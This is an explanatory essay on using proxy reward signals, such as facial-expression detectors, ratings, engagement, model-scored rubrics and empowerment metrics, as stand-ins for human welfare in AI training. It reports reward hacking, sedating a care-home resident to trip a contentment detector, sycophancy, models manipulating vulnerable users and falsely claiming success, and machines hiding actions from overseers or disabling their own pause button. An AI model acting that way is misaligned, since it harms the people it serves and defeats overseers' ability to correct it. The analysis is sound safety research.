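# Proxy reward signals for human welfare: how reliable they must be and which errors to accept

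## Welfare, its proxies and the errors a proxy can make

A proxy reward is a measurable signal that designers use to train a learning system when they cannot measure what they care about well enough to use it directly. For a system meant to be good for people, the proxy stands in for human welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. The proxy can be a satisfaction rating, a reading of a person's face or another program's score.

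Proxies are also familiar outside computing. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions schooling, where people care about education and measure test scores, and economic policy, where they care about welfare and measure GDP. Often the proxy works well enough. The risk is proxy failure, in which the true reward (what the designer wants to increase, here welfare) falls or stops rising because the system is optimising the proxy.

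### How a reward shapes a system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, without showing it the right action. The system acts, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training changes that rule.

The number comes from the reward function, usually a very small piece of the code. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates its influence with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. Such a program keeps getting better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but if the signs are swapped, it keeps getting better at losing, which in Reversi is effectively a different game.

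Developers train language models in the same way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes r\*(x, y) for the true reward of giving output y in situation x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy, which developers build from human annotations, labels by other AI systems, or programs that check the answer. The difference r\* − r̃ is the proxy gap. A gap is not always harmful, since a rater who marks every answer two points too low still ranks them correctly. The survey therefore uses the term misspecification only when the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true reward.

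A reward arrives after the act, so a system that plans needs a way to judge actions beforehand. It uses a learned value function, which learns to predict reward and so determines which plans look attractive. Training pulls these predictions towards the actual rewards in situations the system has met, but in other situations the two can differ. *Reward function design*, a companion to the essay on AlphaZero, gives a human example. Taking a highly addictive drug would be rewarding, yet many people avoid it because they do not want to become addicted. Their learned value function prevails over their reward function. Some people who are already addicted even take a medicine that blocks the reward. A correct reward therefore does not guarantee that the system will favour the right plans, and a correction after the act can come too late, as in the post's example of a plan to edit the reward function.

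The essay on AlphaZero treats hunger and pain as parts of a reward function in the human brain. They are examples of drives, which are lasting sources of reward or punishment that evolution or a programmer has built in and from which a system learns its particular wants. Whether the brain does reinforcement learning is controversial, as a reply beneath the essay acknowledges, and much of the disagreement depends on how broadly the term is defined. Drives are a useful concept for a programmer either way. A machine that received a reward whenever the people near it were doing well would have something like a drive to care about them, but we don't have code that can detect when people are doing well.

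### Why welfare cannot itself be the reward

There is no such code, for several reasons. Welfare is partly private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* observes that pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when someone has to weigh one person's experience against another's. Much of welfare is also delayed. Whether a move to a new town did a person good may not be clear for years. Some philosophers also hold that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which declines, even if both contain the same total good, and a measurement taken at a single moment could not capture that difference.

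The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, divides the subjective side of welfare into people's evaluations of their lives, their feelings, and their sense of living well and with purpose. Statisticians measure all three by questionnaire, and they get the most accurate answers about feelings when they ask about a short period, such as the last 24 hours. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in national household surveys, most of them every year. An annual figure for a national sample may be useful to a finance ministry, but it is nearly useless to a learning system that needs a number every few minutes about one particular person. Even a perfect questionnaire about subjective well-being would leave out part of welfare, since the OECD counts subjective well-being as only one component of well-being, alongside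 others such as health, safety and social connections.

The remaining reason is that people disagree about what welfare is. Theories of welfare are standardly divided into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are actually satisfied. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, adds perfectionism, the view that the good lies in exercising characteristic human capacities well. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats perfectionism as one explanation of why an item belongs on an objective list.

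This dispute matters to a designer because each account of welfare favours a different signal. A hedonist would naturally measure how someone feels from moment to moment. The best-known objection to hedonism, Robert Nozick's experience machine, is in effect an objection to that proxy. A person plugged into the machine has a perfect illusion of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and the signal would stay at its maximum. Most people recoil from plugging in because they want to actually do these things.

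A desire theorist will look at choices. Economists turned to preferences partly because choices, unlike pleasures, can be observed. But choices can mislead too. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that is free and always available, gives no pleasure, and causes severe suffering to anyone who has started on it and then goes without. The addict wants the drug every morning and gets it, so a signal that counted satisfied desires would record a success every day.

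One remedy is to give priority to a person's desires about life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) pairs that version of the theory with survey questions on life satisfaction. It also reports Michael Plant's objection that if only self-chosen desires count, people can make their lives go as well as possible by choosing desires that are trivially easy to fulfil. A system trained on life satisfaction could similarly raise the score by lowering what people hope for.

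Objective-list theories of welfare suggest other signals, such as medical records or hours spent in company. An outsider can check these, but they can look excellent while the person is miserable, which is the practical side of the complaint that such theories are élitist.

The Happier Lives Institute is fairly relaxed about the disagreement because, it argues, a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on every plausible theory. *Positive Alignment* describes a chain in which virtue helps people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. The measures do mostly agree, although a high income does more for life satisfaction than for day-to-day feeling. But they agree about lives as people now lead them, in which the various goods tend to occur together. Training that selects for one good may not preserve the others, so the present agreement is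 weak evidence about what would happen if a signal were strongly optimised.

### Omission, misweighting and mere correlation

Even after a designer has settled what welfare consists in, a proxy can depart from it, and Neth classifies these departures by their form. A subset proxy is sensitive to only some of the features that matter, as a step counter measures only one aspect of health. Another proxy may include every feature but weight them incorrectly. For example, if the true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, a designer may simply use x + y. A proxy can also measure none of the features that matter and instead track something that tends to accompany them.

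*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts proxies along similar lines and gives examples from simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. One form of omission in its scheme is measuring only in some places or at some times. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The equivalent in a care home would be a contentment sensor in the lounge and none in the bedrooms.

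Wrong weights are sometimes the mildest fault in a proxy, but even a small error in them can do serious harm. Of the four misweighted proxies that Pan and colleagues tested, their tally lists only one, which penalised lane changes too lightly, as lowering the true reward. Longer training eventually lowered it in the Atari game too, where the tally records no harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a more severe example. In its model, an agent can reach a terminal goal, which has a large reward M, through an instrumental goal that is only a means to it. The faulty proxy also gives a small reward for the instrumental goal. An agent that stays there receives M/20 on average, for ever. Moving on to the terminal goal earns M but commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state, so the average is lower. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore never moves on.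 A carer paid a little for each medical appointment and well for a recovery might face a similar temptation.

Pan and colleagues cite recommender systems as a case where the proxy merely correlates with the true aim. Users' subjective well-being is difficult to measure, so engineers use clicks or watch-time instead. The paper's traffic simulation shows how such a correlation can fail. The true aim was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. A small neural network controlling a car on a slip road learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. A larger network learned to stop the car before it merged. The many cars already on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

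These kinds of error are not always easy to separate. Pan and colleagues group an epidemic proxy that ignores political cost with proxies that substitute one measure for another, though on Neth's definition it is an omission. A signal can also have several faults at once. A detector that judges contentment from a face relies on a correlation between the two, and even when it judges correctly, contentment leaves out a good deal of welfare. The proxy loss of such a signal is the true reward lost by maximising it.

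### The home-care assistant and its two detectors

A hypothetical assistant program runs an old man's household. It talks with him, plans his day, phones his relatives and dispenses his medicines. Periodically, a detector examines him through a camera and classifies him as content or not content, and the assistant receives a reward whenever the result is "content". The assistant can earn this reward by caring for him well, but also by giving him a sedative.

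Suppose the sedative only dulls him. He feels little of anything, he would refuse it if asked, and he misses out on the conversation he would otherwise have had. Sedation then leaves him worse off on all three accounts of welfare, so the example does not depend on which is right. A drug that made him blissful would be a harder case, since some hedonists would deny that the detector was wrong.

The detector can be wrong in two ways. In a false positive, it rewards the assistant although the man's welfare was not served, for example when he is wretched or sedated. In a false negative, it withholds the reward although his welfare was served, for example when he is enjoying the radio with a blank face.

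What the assistant learns depends less on how often a detector errs than on whether the assistant can influence the errors. An error is random if, given the true outcome, it does not depend on anything the assistant does. A faulty camera that garbles readings regardless of how the man has spent his day produces random errors. Low sun that makes every face look cheerful at four o'clock also produces random errors, even though its cause is regular, as long as the assistant controls neither the blinds nor where the man sits.

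If the system controls the blinds, the same glare becomes an exploitable error, a false positive that the system can trigger often enough for training to push it toward doing so. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal treatment of this problem, in which an agent may come to prefer states where a sensory error yields the maximum reward while the true reward is small. Penalties have the same weakness. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* notes that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function responds only to detected lies. An undetected lie is in effect a false positive, and a system can produce more of them by lying more carefully.

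That definition includes "often enough" because an assistant that learns purely by trial and error never collects the reward for giving a sedative if it never happens to give one. An assistant that plans may not need to give one by chance first, since its learned value function can rate an untried plan highly for resembling plans that earned reward. False negatives can also depend on the assistant's behaviour. If the camera does not cover the garden, the assistant misses out on reward when it takes the man outdoors, so training will tend to make it keep him inside.

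Whether training finds an error also depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training selects for behaviour that earns high proxy reward. Pan and colleagues use a related concept, optimisation power, for the range of policies an agent can effectively search. This range grows with the size of the model, the length of training, and the fineness of the agent's actions and observations. Weak pressure might only make the assistant a slightly more attentive carer, while stronger pressure is more likely to teach it to raise its proxy reward with drugs from the medicine cabinet.

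Suppose the designer is choosing between two detectors. The noisy detector is often wrong, but its errors are random and go in both directions. The sedation-blind detector is nearly always right, but it classifies sedated people as content. The designer tests both on recordings of ordinary care, which is the reference policy, meaning the behaviour before optimisation on which the designer measures a proxy's reliability. Carers in the recordings seldom sedate anyone, so the sedation-blind detector's one flaw rarely affects its results, and it scores much better than the noisy detector.

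The test is accurate for the reference policy, but training changes what the assistant does. The noisy detector will keep misreading contented and discontented people at the rates found in the test, because nothing the assistant does can alter those rates. The sedation-blind detector will produce a false positive every time the assistant gives the sedative, and each one earns a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but the proxy becomes unreliable once outputs are unfamiliar. The point at which the sedation-blind detector's false positives outweigh its better test result depends on how often the noisy detector errs and how much harm a sedated day does.

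## The signals proposed or used in place of welfare, and how they have misled

### Faces, voices and bodies

The sedation-blind detector resembles a real proposal from *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), in which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard described a way to make machines love people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into a far more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that people's happiness rewarded it and their unhappiness punished it.

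Expressions are useful as a signal because they arrive second by second, which no survey can match, and because people who have no reason to pretend mostly look pleased when they are pleased. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a superintelligent machine rewarded for happy expressions might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. He argued that photographs of smiling people fit both the concept "happy person" and the concept "smile-shaped pattern", and do not show which one the engineers meant. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the difference stays hidden until the machine has other ways to get them.

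Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any present-day human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that happiness has no natural boundary for a learner to find. He argued that people draw the boundary using everything else they value, so a powerful machine will keep producing cases that the training examples don't cover.

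Hibbard's reply seems fair about the pictures, since a better recogniser would remove that false positive. It is much less effective for real faces, because a drug that makes people smile produces real smiles, and even a recogniser that never misread an expression would reward the machine for giving people the drug. The exchange relied on thought experiments, so it can show that the failure is possible but very little about how soon a given machine would fail this way.

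The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object that developers typically reward a language model by having an expert grade its advice before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it limits the model, which cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They would rather use grounded rewards, which depend on what happens afterwards. A health assistant's reward might be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, or on the user's own report of how bad a headache is.

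Grounded rewards are attractive as a signal of welfare because a patient's headache is closer to the patient's welfare than an expert's opinion of the treatment is. But if they replace expert prejudgement, the expert can no longer reject a plan that includes a sedative before the patient takes it, because a grounded reward arrives only after the dose.

No single measurement would suit every purpose, so Silver and Sutton add a neural network that would select and combine measurements according to the user's goal. The user's satisfaction would adjust the network over time. The machine could then detect that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. If it were rewarded for maximising paperclips, people's alarm would alter the reward well before the machine had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set one another when they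 see somebody gaming them, and they concede that the approach offers no guarantee.

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to write reward functions for such machines, disagrees strongly in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that somebody has to turn each of these quantities into code, and that a machine can usually increase the coded version more easily than the good it stands for. If "steps taken" means steps that a wearable tracker registers, the machine can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It can produce "sleep" with drugs. Silver had said on a podcast that a system could learn from people's "distress signals and their happiness signals", which is close to Hibbard's idea. Byrnes answers that a machine could get more happiness signals and fewer distress signals by coercing people or altering them.

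He takes the second layer to be a small learning system that sets the weights on, say, a hundred measurements, though the proposal is brief and he is unsure he has understood it. This layer does not reassure him, because a clever method of choosing weights does not help if every possible weighting makes the machine dangerous.

Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton mainly over whether people can keep correcting the reward. He accepts that engineers today can train a system, look at what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result, and he expects this to keep working for a while. He argues that it will stop working once a machine plans well enough to foresee that people may edit it or switch it off, because it will then treat them as obstacles and may hide what it is doing. Silver and Sutton's safeguard depends on complaints reaching the reward, and such a machine would gain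 by preventing the complaints. Rewarding only the next hour's results would remove much of the incentive for elaborate schemes, but Byrnes thinks it would also remove the long-term planning that makes the approach worth having.

Neither side offers an experiment. Byrnes is also writing about future machines that learn nearly everything from reward, and he exempts current language models, which take most of their habits from human text. His argument therefore barely applies to a present-day fitness app. It is more persuasive as a claim about strong optimisation, where it doesn't depend on the heart monitor being faulty. He does think a suitable reward exists, because something in the human brain makes other people's feelings matter to us. He calls part of this mechanism Sympathy Reward.

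### Ratings and clicks

The evidence on user ratings includes a failure in ChatGPT, a widely used product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses aimed at pleasing users, which flattered them but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

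The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That reasoning is plausible, but it applies only to the thumbs-down. People press thumbs-up for merely agreeable answers as well as correct ones, and they do so within seconds, before they have acted on the advice. By OpenAI's account, the change also weakened its primary reward signal, so the added reward did part of its damage that way, even though it was informative by itself.

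The checks before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem, though some testers said that the model seemed slightly "off". The company launched the update because users liked it in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. But those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely what users like at the time. A model that had learned to please would do well on both, so the A/B results added little evidence that the update was good for users, and the testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence.

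OpenAI's account is an after-the-fact diagnosis of one failure. The developer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the longer one to the report engineers write after an outage, and as evidence it deserves about the same weight as such a report. It does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the rest of the update.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it would address sycophancy by giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that pleases the user at first but goes wrong within days. It would help less with a user who grows dependent on the flattery, because that user might report being satisfied for years.

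*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already reported a more extreme version of the failure under controlled conditions. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. One model told a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week, and in the booking tasks models claimed success when they had failed.

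Their most troubling result was that even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A random sample of conversations would therefore have shown mostly good behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and using a judge model to filter bad conversations out of the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

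The users were artificial, and the researchers decided how many of them were vulnerable, so the study cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for manipulating them. It does show that rarity does not make a false positive safer when it is confined to a small group whose members the system can identify.

Engagement signals, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, are even easier to collect than ratings, because nobody has to press a rating button. They track welfare to the extent that people spend time on what does them good. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how far this holds on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared the top posts from Twitter's engagement-based ranking for each user with the latest posts from the accounts that user followed, and asked the user about both.

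The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and readers said that these made them feel worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the ranking's selection overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose. The signal was therefore of some use, and it failed mainly on posts that people react to without being glad they saw them.

Milli and colleagues then worked out what Twitter users would have seen if the site had ranked posts by users' stated preferences. Their feeds would have contained less anger and hostility, but the change might also have strengthened echo chambers. A stated preference is also a proxy, since it records only what a reader thinks of a post at the time. The audit cannot show whether a year of either feed would leave the reader better off.

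### Checklists scored by a model

Ratings and clicks depend on the user's own reaction. Developers can instead assess whether an answer was good, and many now use a rubric when no program can check this. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. If a parent asks about a baby's fever, the criteria might include saying when to call a doctor and mentioning fluids. These criteria replace a vague overall verdict with specific questions that a physician could settle. The reward is still far from a measure of welfare, because it depends only on the answer and not on what happens to the baby.

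Such a reward can go wrong because the judge credits an answer for meeting a criterion it fails, or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these faults. They trained copies of one small language model on about 12,500 medical questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) for one copy and a stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) for another. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in the training, rechecked the answers.

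Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly refused credit for 6.8%. The strong judge agreed on 92.1%, wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly refused credit for 3.2%. Each judge's figures add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts. The chance that the weak judge credits a criterion that the answer fails must therefore be higher than 10.3%.

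To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, every 25 training steps. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it, which is a cautious standard. The wrong share of new credits, by weight, grew from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge, with no upward trend.

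Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on, suggest that training with the weak judge did real damage. The weak-judge model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge model was still improving at the end. The starting level of 39% does not by itself show that the model had learned to exploit the judge, because a careless judge gives some new credit by mistake anyway. The share of mistaken credit may also have grown because the model was running out of criteria it could honestly meet.

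In about 36% of the cases where the judges wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge filled in something the answer had left unsaid, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A model can cause a judge to make all of these errors by mentioning many relevant things and committing to few. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise find that rubric judges err mostly by accepting too much. They also find that errors do most harm when the system can reproduce them, as with the sedation-blind detector, though the controlled experiments behind that finding come mostly from mathematics and code.

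Using a better judge did not fix the other fault. When the panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of the medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost almost three for conciseness, about one each for relevance and overall quality, and nearly one for factual correctness.

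Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the make-up of the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was true or left something out. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is far easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. They call this evidence correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once.

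*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in a different model and attributes much of it to adding up the scores for separate criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points with advice that nobody asked for. The study scored answers to the same medical questions in two ways. Coverage was the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be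 buried in verbose text.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming an extra clinical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the crucial recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore omit the crucial recommendation, name an extra clinical item and still score well above the original.

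Next they grouped the criteria without rewording them, so that a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Their full method, which also let certain failures cancel a whole group, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model's cautious answers met fewer of the detailed criteria. The two explanations are compatible, since adding up the criteria accounts for part of the damage and missing criteria could account for much of the rest.

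In the same study, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model in creative writing, which is a reason not to generalise too quickly. A story may still be good despite one weak paragraph, but medical advice that fails to mention calling an ambulance is bad whatever else it contains. Welfare seems more like the medical case in some respects, since an excellent lunch does not make up for the home-care assistant forgetting the old man's heart tablets.

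Language models gave nearly all the verdicts in both studies. The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which is reassuring for ordinary answers but less so for answers from models trained against a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against more careful, reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the judge reserved for the final evaluation.

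### Keeping people's options open

Another approach measures how much a person is able to do, rather than their feelings, their reactions or the quality of a machine's help. It goes back to empowerment, a quantity defined by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build a related measure and propose it as the goal of a general-purpose AI system. They avoid guessing what people want, because wants change and behaviour does not reveal them reliably.

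The measure begins with a wide range of events that a person might conceivably want to bring about. For each such goal g, the machine estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it by trying. The estimate allows for what the person knows, how often they make mistakes and how other people will behave. The person's power, in bits, is then

W = log₂ [V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + …],

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of one half, and therefore log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

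This measure handles the sedative fairly well. A sedated man can achieve almost nothing he might try to do, so his power falls sharply even if he looks contented. The measure also discourages a machine from giving people too many choices. In a simple case with n options, each serving a different goal, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how accurately the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that gives about six.

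Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that favours those with little power. Under their rule, no benefit to someone who already has at least a choice between two things can justify taking away another person's last such choice. They also have the machine favour better actions without always taking the best one, as a hedge against whatever the measure leaves out.

The experimental support is small. In a simulated grid, a locked door stood between a simulated human and a goal that the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. No real person took part, and being better off in such a grid consists almost entirely of being able to reach more places.

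Heitzig and Potham analyse simple situations on paper and find that the machine would check before carrying out an irreversible order, and would generally follow social norms. They also find less welcome behaviour. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to get in each other's way, and might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful. It could also end up with more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether all such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total human power. That reason is convincing only to someone who already accepts their measure of human power as the right goal.

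Another difficulty is that the machine calculates V(g) from its own model of the world and the people in it, whereas a camera responds to something in the room. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training of the model could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the machine works from a convenient but inaccurate picture. An assistant that overrated the old man's ability to manage a complicated telephone menu would credit him with power he does not have.

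Even an accurate measure of power would leave out much of welfare. Heitzig and Potham may be right that power is essential for wellbeing, but it does not follow that power is enough. A man in constant pain still has a great deal of power if he can telephone his friends, spend his money and travel where he likes.

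## How a drive is learned from a welfare signal

Most people who see a friend in pain want the pain to stop, even when they gain nothing from it. Byrnes thinks that evolution produced this concern through a proxy reward inside the brain, and that engineers might copy parts of it. He described a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and has since considered what it would do in a machine that learned as a brain does. Nobody has built such a machine. His account traces a welfare signal from seeing someone's face to forming a plan, so we can identify where errors enter. But the account is a hypothesis, and he is much more confident in its early steps than in its later ones.

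### From a face to a plan

In this model, the brain has two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a picture of the world. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the drives and follows rules set by the genes. Connecting the two is difficult because what a woman knows about her friend's loneliness, for example, is a pattern of connections that her genes could not have specified in advance, so no inherited rule can refer to it.

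Byrnes's solution begins with crude innate detectors. Circuits in the brainstem react to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk, and any of them can switch on an internal signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". Byrnes compares these circuits, which respond to simple patterns, to a spider detector that also reacts to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. Errors about who counts as a person start with these detectors and can exclude someone from every later step.

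A detector that needed a face in view would not respond to the thought of a friend in another town. Byrnes therefore adds a predictor, a small circuit that learns which thoughts tend to accompany the person signal and can then switch the signal on by itself. He proposes that it learns only while a person is present. People usually think of a friend when the friend is absent, so a predictor that also learned at those times would stop responding to the thought. This restriction also means that an early mistake can last, since hours of thinking about absent people will not correct it.

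The system must then work out how the other person feels. According to Byrnes, another predictor has already learned to connect a person's own conscious feelings with the bodily states behind them, so that the idea of stress is linked to actual stress. When the person signal comes on, attention to one's own body lapses for a fraction of a second. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment probably concerns the other person, and the predictor reads it out as it would one's own. If the boss looks stressed, the drives receive something like "stress, but not mine".

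This method takes labels that the brain learned on itself and applies them to other people, so it goes wrong when those people are different. *Social drives 2* (2025) gives the example of an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him win a videogame and beams afterwards, although the adult has twice said he doesn't care. In the same way, a carer who loves conversation could exhaust an old man who prefers silence. A good actor can also fake the feelings that the predictor reads.

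Even accurate readings would cover only feelings. Byrnes argues that the inherited part of the brain has built-in signals for pain and pleasure but no concept of a saxophone, so it couldn't use the information that a friend is looking at one. If so, the drive responds to only one component of welfare and misses what the experience machine thought experiment shows hedonism to miss, such as whether a person's pleasant experiences are real.

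Engineers would not have to copy all of this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes leans towards letting a machine watch a lot of video until it forms its own concepts of human emotions. Engineers would then look inside the machine, find those concepts and label them. A wrong label would probably do more harm than misreading one face, because it would distort every later reading that relied on the concept. Byrnes adds that engineers have no full account of human emotions to work from, and he does not know whether the fragments they have are enough.

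Once the drive has a reading, it issues a reward if the other person seems to feel pleasure and a punishment if they seem to feel displeasure. Two more quantities affect the result. One records whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other is the momentary bodily arousal that the person provokes, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but a simplified version of the rule would be

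reward = f × a × p,

where p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), a is arousal, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a friend seems to be in pain, with p = −2, a = 0.5 and f = 1, the reward is −1. If f changes to −1, the same pain yields a reward of +1, which is spite. If a is close to zero, the pain hardly registers. The drive can therefore do harm even when it reads the feeling perfectly. Byrnes would keep f positive in a machine, though he worries that leaving out an emotion such as spite might spoil the machine's reading of other people.

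Each error affects only a single reward until the learned value function starts to predict these rewards. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains that whatever concept was active just before a reward comes to seem good in itself, and continues to seem good as long as it predicts reward. One misread smile makes little difference, but a hundred of the same kind will make such smiles attractive as a goal. The system will then seek out situations that produce them, which are the ones where its readings are least reliable.

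The same learning gives the system a reason to look away, because the punishment depends on thinking that a friend is suffering. The system can end it by helping the friend or by changing what it thinks. *Social drives 1* lists five ways for sympathy to miss someone. The observer may pay no attention to the sufferer, or may see them as less than a person, as an enemy, as unimportant, or as doing fine. Byrnes calls these false negatives, because sympathy fails to respond. Their effect on learning resembles that of false positives, since the observer feels better although the sufferer does not. People can also exploit these errors, because they have a good deal of control over what they pay attention to.

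Byrnes tries to explain why people attend to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that anxiety keeps their attention on the problem, that love and a general interest in other people play a part, and that people like to think of themselves as compassionate. An artificial carer with a drive for sympathy but none of these other motives might learn to avoid the old man's room on his bad days.

The last step is planning, where a want learned from misreadings can favour plans that the system has never tried.

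### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the reward a person gets from thinking that a friend feels good and the punishment from thinking that the friend feels bad. It makes people generally want others to have more pleasure and less suffering, and Byrnes traces much of human morality to it. It also inclines people to override one another's wishes. His examples are the temptation to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink and the lobotomies that doctors once performed.

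He expects this pull to win completely in a superintelligent machine with no other social drive. *Notes* imagines a machine that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin through a drip. This could happen even if the machine read people's feelings correctly, because they might really feel wonderful. The error would lie in what the drive leaves out. The home-care assistant would be more strongly drawn to a drug that made the old man blissful than to the sedative, which only dulls him.

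Approval Reward comes from the same circuit. The innate detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about us. The circuit then picks up how they feel about us in particular. From many such moments we learn to want others to like and admire us, without needing a separate drive for it.

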